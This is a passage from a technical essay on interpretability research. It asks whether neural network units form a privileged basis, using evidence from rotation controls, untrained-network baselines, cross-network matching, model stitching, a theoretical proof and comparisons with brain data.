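- **No nearby direction beats a unit.** Any small turn away from a unit's axis makes it less interpretable.
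- **The network computes with the unit axes.** The layer's calculations depend on those particular axes, whether or not people can read them.

If units reliably score higher than the average direction, the layer has a privileged basis, at least in the minimal sense that something distinguishes its axes. If nothing did, training would be as likely to produce a rotated version of the layer as the original, and the two would score equally well on average. A single rotation might give a misleading result by chance, but a difference that recurs over many rotations and several networks must have a cause. The units could still be the wrong axes, as in the earlier example of four units and six concepts.

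### A layer of 256 perfect units

The size of a win can also mislead, because a rotation changes more than how readable each axis is. Suppose that a layer has 256 units for 256 equally common concepts, and that each unit has the value 1 when its own concept is present and 0 otherwise. After a random rotation Q, channel i has the value

rᵢ(x) = sum of Qᵢₖ over the concepts k present in x.

The weights Qᵢₖ are typically about 1/16 ≈ 0.06 in size, and the largest of a channel's 256 weights is about 0.18.

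If each input contains only one concept, the channel's value is its weight on that concept, so the value is highest when the concept with the largest weight is present. The top 1/256 of inputs for each channel are then exactly the inputs with that concept. A program that marks them gets an overlap of 1, as it does for an original unit.

The number of unique detectors falls anyway, because two channels can have their largest weight on the same concept. The chance that all 256 channels miss a given concept is about

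(1 − 1/256)²⁵⁶ ≈ 0.37,

so the count drops from 256 to about 162, or by 37%, even though every channel still detects one concept perfectly.

Now suppose that each input contains ten concepts. Each concept is present in 3.9% of inputs, so the program marks the top 3.9%. An original unit still has an overlap of 1. In a rotated channel, the concept with the largest weight adds 0.18, but the other nine together add noise with a standard deviation of √9/16 ≈ 0.19, which is about as large.

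The channel then passes its threshold on about 17% of the inputs that contain its top concept and 3.4% of those that do not. Inputs without the concept are about 25 times as common, so they make up most of the marked inputs. Since the program marks as many inputs as contain the concept, the overlap is

0.17 / (2 − 0.17) ≈ 0.09.

The network dissection program is stricter and marks only the top 0.5%. If the units' values varied slightly, so that the program could rank them, an original unit would score about 0.13 and a typical rotated channel about 0.03. Most rotated channels would therefore fall below the cut-off of 0.04 for a detector.

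The count of unique detectors therefore exaggerates part of the loss, because it ignores repeats. The rest of the loss is real and comes from concepts that occur together. Photographs usually show several objects, materials and colours at once, so both effects should occur in real layers.

Repeats, where several axes match the same concept, probably explain little of the 80% drop that Bau and colleagues reported. In the breakdown from Bau's thesis, 72 concepts had a matching unit before the rotation and 18 had a matching axis after it. If the rotated axes matched those 72 concepts at random, about 21 matching axes would cover 18 of them. At least 72 units matched a concept originally, so the number of matching axes would have fallen by about 70% or more. This estimate of the drop would be too high if many rotated axes matched the same few common concepts. But Godfrey and colleagues measured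 the share of axes that were interpretable, which repeats do not affect, and that share also fell when they rotated an ordinary ResNet-50.

### Stricter controls

Different controls rule out different explanations for a win:

| Control | What a win for units would show |
|---|---|
| full random rotation | units beat the average direction |
| small random rotations | units beat typical directions close to them |
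| random directions that are active as rarely as units | the advantage does not come only from firing rarely |
| PCA or ICA axes | units beat axes fitted to the layer's statistics |
| the same comparison in an untrained network | training produced the advantage, if units win only after it |

The small rotations that Bau and colleagues tried are good evidence that units beat typical directions close to them. They do not show that no nearby direction beats a unit, because a small random turn almost never heads towards a better direction. Suppose that the ideal direction for "dog" lies 26 degrees from a unit's axis, and that a direction's score is the cosine of its angle to that ideal. The unit scores 0.90. Turning its axis by 21 degrees, about the size of the smallest rotation in that experiment, gives

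cos 21° · cos 26° + sin 21° · sin 26° · r ≈ 0.84 + 0.16r,

where r is 1 if the turn heads straight for the ideal and 0 if it heads off at a right angle. In 256 dimensions, r is typically about 1/16 in size, so nearly every random turn lowers the score to between 0.82 and 0.86. A turn would need an r of about 0.38, six times the typical size, to do any good. The experiment would therefore show a steady decline even if every unit had a much better direction 26 degrees away.

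The claim that no nearby direction is more interpretable than a neuron has little support so far. A proper test would start from a neuron's direction, adjust it to raise its interpretability score on one set of inputs, and check the score on another set. Bills and colleagues instead started their search in GPT-2 XL from random directions, and did not show how close the directions they found were to any neuron.

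Random directions also differ from units in how often they are active. If each of 256 units fires independently on 2% of inputs, a mixture of all of them is non-zero on

1 − 0.98²⁵⁶ ≈ 99%

of inputs. Units might then be easier to describe simply because they fire rarely. Network dissection partly controls for this, since it marks the top 0.5% of positions for every axis, rotated or not. Explanation scores based on correlation do not.

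Researchers could match the two more closely by setting small values along a random direction to zero. In the early Pythia-70M tests, this did not noticeably improve the scores of random directions in an MLP layer. Researchers could also mix only a few units. In this example, a mixture of three would be active on about 6% of inputs. If units clearly beat such mixtures, rare firing could not fully explain the difference.

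Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, built a control of this kind to test whether features from sparse autoencoders match better between networks than neurons do. The features could match better just because there are more of them and each is active less often, so they also tested autoencoders with the same design but random weights. A random autoencoder has as many features as a trained one and the same limit on how many can be active at once, but its directions aren't fitted to the layer. Scoring a layer's units against these features would be a fairer test than scoring them against ordinary random directions.

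PCA axes come from the layer's own activations, but they may be no tougher a control than random directions, because PCA uses only variances and correlations. In the layer of 256 perfect units, all the units vary equally and are almost uncorrelated, so PCA's choice of rotation is almost arbitrary, and the units would beat its axes for the same reason they beat random ones. ICA finds directions whose values are as independent as possible and should recover the original units, so tying with ICA would be a better result for units than beating PCA. In one MLP layer of Pythia-70M, neither PCA nor ICA gave higher explanation scores than the neurons.

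### Untrained networks

None of these controls shows whether training is responsible for a win. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* compares sparse autoencoders trained on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters to sparse autoencoders trained on versions of the same models with random weights. Some versions had the models' weights from the very start of training. Others had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. In another control, each token received a new random vector every time it appeared, so the model's input contained no consistent information about words.

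The researchers sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and had a language model describe them. They then gave the language model passages with certain tokens marked and had it use the description to judge whether the marked tokens were the ones that activated the feature. For Pythia-6.9B, features from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained network, while the control with inconsistent words scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in small models. Bricken and colleagues had also found a clear gap in their one-layer transformer.

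A random network can give such results because it still treats a given word consistently. The word "bank" starts from the same vector each time, so its activations in later layers are also similar, and an autoencoder can find a direction for them. The researchers suggest that random networks preserve sparse structure already in the text, or perhaps even add some, but they have not determined the cause.

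They did find a difference in what the features responded to. They used entropy to measure how widely a feature's activity spread over tokens. Entropy is 0 for a feature that fires on a single token and 3 bits for one that fires equally on eight. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers. In the random models, most features responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth. Training therefore seems to produce more abstract features, but the usual scores do not measure how abstract a feature is.

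Units also need an untrained baseline. In a layer with normally distributed starting weights, units cannot have an advantage over rotated axes before the activation function. They might have one afterwards, because ReLU sets many of each unit's values to zero and a rotation mixes those zeros with other values. A researcher could measure this advantage in the untrained network and attribute only the increase to training.

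### Whether separately trained networks share axes

Comparing networks with each other requires no labels, descriptions or judges. If the axes of a layer were arbitrary, two networks trained from different random weights would have unrelated axes, even if they represented the same information. So if the same units keep appearing across networks, something must favour those axes.

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four slightly modified AlexNets on ImageNet from different starting weights. All four reached an accuracy between 58.6% and 58.9%. For every unit in one network, they looked for the unit in the same layer of another network whose values were most strongly correlated with it over the validation images. The best pairs were nearly identical, but many units had no close partner:

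| Layer | Units with no match above a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|
| conv1 | 17% |
| conv2 | 37% |
| conv3 | 63% |
| conv4 | 92% |
| conv5 | 75% |

If the axes are arbitrary, it is hard to explain why even 25% of conv5 units had a partner. Suppose the first network's 256 units were all independent, and the second network's units were a random rotation of them. The best correlation for a typical unit would then be about 0.18, the size of the largest weight in the earlier example, and almost no unit would have a match as high as 0.5. This comparison is only a rough guide, because real units are correlated with each other, which makes good matches easier to find by chance.

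Li and colleagues then tried to predict each unit in one network from a weighted sum of units in the other, with a penalty on using many of them. They needed an average of 4.7 units per prediction in conv1 and 2.5 in conv2. They concluded that small groups of units often cover the same part of the activation space in both networks but divide it differently. For example, one network might use six units for faces and another five. In conv3 to conv5, the predictions were poor even without the penalty, and they could not explain why.

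They did not compare units with rotated axes. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) added this control by rotating one of the two networks in small steps and measuring the match at each step. Its score also works for layers of different sizes, because a unit can divide its match among several partners. When the layers are the same size, the score is the average correlation under the best one-to-one pairing.

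The match between networks fell steadily as the rotation grew, in both early and late layers. The same happened in comparisons between a ResNet20 and a VGG16, and between networks trained on different photograph datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Separately trained networks therefore share their unit axes to some degree.

The size of the fall is harder to interpret, because rotation also makes the values less sparse. A unit that is on for 2% of inputs and off for the rest can have a correlation of at most about 0.35 with a normally distributed value. A rotated axis has values close to normally distributed, so it would match such a unit poorly even if the two agreed as closely as possible. Sparsity alone does not explain why the original units match, since two rarely active units have little correlation unless they tend to fire on the same inputs.

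To judge whether two networks share a basis, it is better to measure how far their match falls under rotation than how high it is. Brown and colleagues found that two untrained networks with random weights matched better than two trained ones at all but the narrowest widths, and they took this as evidence against a shared basis. But the match between untrained networks can't show that their axes are special if every rotation of their sums is equally likely. They may match well because untrained units mostly respond to simple properties such as brightness, so nearly any two of them are correlated.

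Brown and colleagues also copied early layers from one network, froze them, and trained new networks on top. Copying just two blocks of layers made the later units match much better. So a layer's axes depend partly on the axes of the layers before it, which helps explain why equally accurate networks can end up with different axes. Brown and colleagues also found that very wide networks matched no better than narrow ones.

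Two networks can represent the same concepts even when their units match poorly. Longon and colleagues point out that if a unit in one network mixes n concepts equally and the matched unit in the other represents just one of them, their correlation is 1/√n, or 0.58 for three concepts. They trained pairs of small networks to store 64 artificial features in 8, 16 or 32 neurons. The two networks in a pair often stored the same features but mixed them differently.

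Replacing the neurons with sparse-autoencoder features greatly improved the match for the networks with 16 and 32 neurons. It also improved the match in a deep layer of ResNet50 and in both tested layers of a vision transformer, but worsened it in a middle layer of ResNet50. Longon and colleagues suggest that the middle layer's units were already fairly well separated and that the autoencoder mostly added errors. If so, units may be the better axes in some layers and learned directions in others, even within one network.

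### Joining two networks together

Matching measures whether units behave alike, but not whether a network can use another network's units. Godfrey and colleagues tested this by stitching, which means connecting the early layers of one trained network to the later layers of another. They froze both parts and trained only the connection between them. The stitching penalty is

(accuracy of A + accuracy of B)/2 − accuracy of the stitched network.

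The stitching experiment used 32 pairs of small convolutional networks with an accuracy of about 91.3% on CIFAR-10. When the connection between two networks could be any linear map between channels, plus a constant, the stitched networks were almost as accurate as the originals. When it could only reorder the channels and multiply each by a positive number, accuracy still fell by less than about 10 percentage points at every layer except one.

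That is a strong result for such a restricted connection, because giving each channel a single partner should have worked very badly if the two networks had represented the same information along unrelated axes. Godfrey and colleagues also tried linear maps that pass on only a limited number of mixtures of channels. These gave much larger penalties, even though the simplest of them has more adjustable numbers than the reordering connection. Reordering still did worse than a free linear map, so the two sets of units are not just reordered copies of each other.

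Stitching bears on the claim that the network computes with the unit axes, and so does rotating a layer before its activation function. Brown and colleagues found that after such a rotation, retraining the later layers left the error about as high as if the rotated layers still had random weights, so the rotated layers had lost most of the benefit of their training. Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that removing units harms particular classes more than removing random directions does, which also supports the claim.

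Together with the imperfect matching, these results suggest that a trained network depends on its own axes, but that another network can do the same task equally well with somewhat different ones. The axes that networks share are also not necessarily interpretable. Longon and colleagues raise the possibility that networks converge on similar *mixtures* of concepts, and Khosla and Williams note that most hidden units have no obvious meaning even though networks rely on them.

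### Why the axes might have to match

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, proved that two networks must share their unit axes under certain conditions. Suppose that in each of two neighbouring layers, a linear map plus a constant turns network A's sums before the activation function into network B's exactly. If the task uses every unit in the earlier layer, each unit there must have its own counterpart in the other network, with the same values apart from a scaling factor.

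The proof for ReLU relies on the bend in its graph at zero. In a layer with sums z₁ and z₂, the output of the next layer bends where z₁ = 0 and where z₂ = 0. If network B applies ReLU along axes rotated by 45 degrees, its output bends where z₁ + z₂ = 0 and where z₁ − z₂ = 0. A linear map can stretch or mix the outputs but cannot move a bend, so the two networks can agree both before and after ReLU only if their axes line up.

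A unit counts as used if its sum crosses zero on some of the task's inputs and the next layer gives it some weight. If solving the task to a given accuracy requires at least m used units in a layer of d units, then at least m/d of the layer's units have a partner. For a task that needs 200 used units in a layer of 256, that is at least 78%. Harder tasks need more used units, so more units must have partners.

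Real networks do not meet these conditions exactly. Li and colleagues obtained poor predictions for conv3 to conv5, which suggests that linear maps between AlexNets can be far from exact. A wide layer may also have many units that its task does not need. Yamins and Nayebi also prove versions of the theorem for approximate agreement. Their result gives a reason to expect shared axes, whether or not anyone can interpret them.

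### Training towards another network's axes, and comparisons with brains

In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* (2025), Srivastava, Williams and colleagues tested whether some axes are better for the task than others. They trained 100 AlexNets and 80 smaller networks on CIFAR-10 and rewarded each one for either matching or not matching the units in one layer of a reference network. At every layer, the networks trained to match were more accurate (p < 0.0001), and the gap was wider in deeper layers.

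They take this as evidence that special axes help a network perform well when its activation function treats those axes differently from other directions. But matching the reference also means copying a good network's representation, which could help regardless of which axes that network uses, and avoiding a match could mean losing useful information. A better control would reward some networks for matching a *rotated* copy of the reference. If these networks did worse than those trained to match the original, the axes would be responsible.

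Brains are a useful comparison because nobody designed them around ReLU. In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) report that axes align between individuals, between artificial networks with different designs and training goals, and between brains and networks trained on the same kind of input. They also found that these axes have practical advantages, including fewer active neurons and less wiring to later stages.

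Khosla and Williams had earlier compared four image networks with brain scans of four people who viewed the same 1,000 photographs. When they predicted the brain responses from any linear mixture of a network's units, they could hardly tell convolutional networks from transformers, or one visual region from another. Matching individual axes separated them, with convolutional networks resembling the brain's object-recognition pathway more closely than transformers did. The brain axes were voxels, small blocks of tissue that each contain very many neurons, so the comparison does not show that single brain neurons match single network units.
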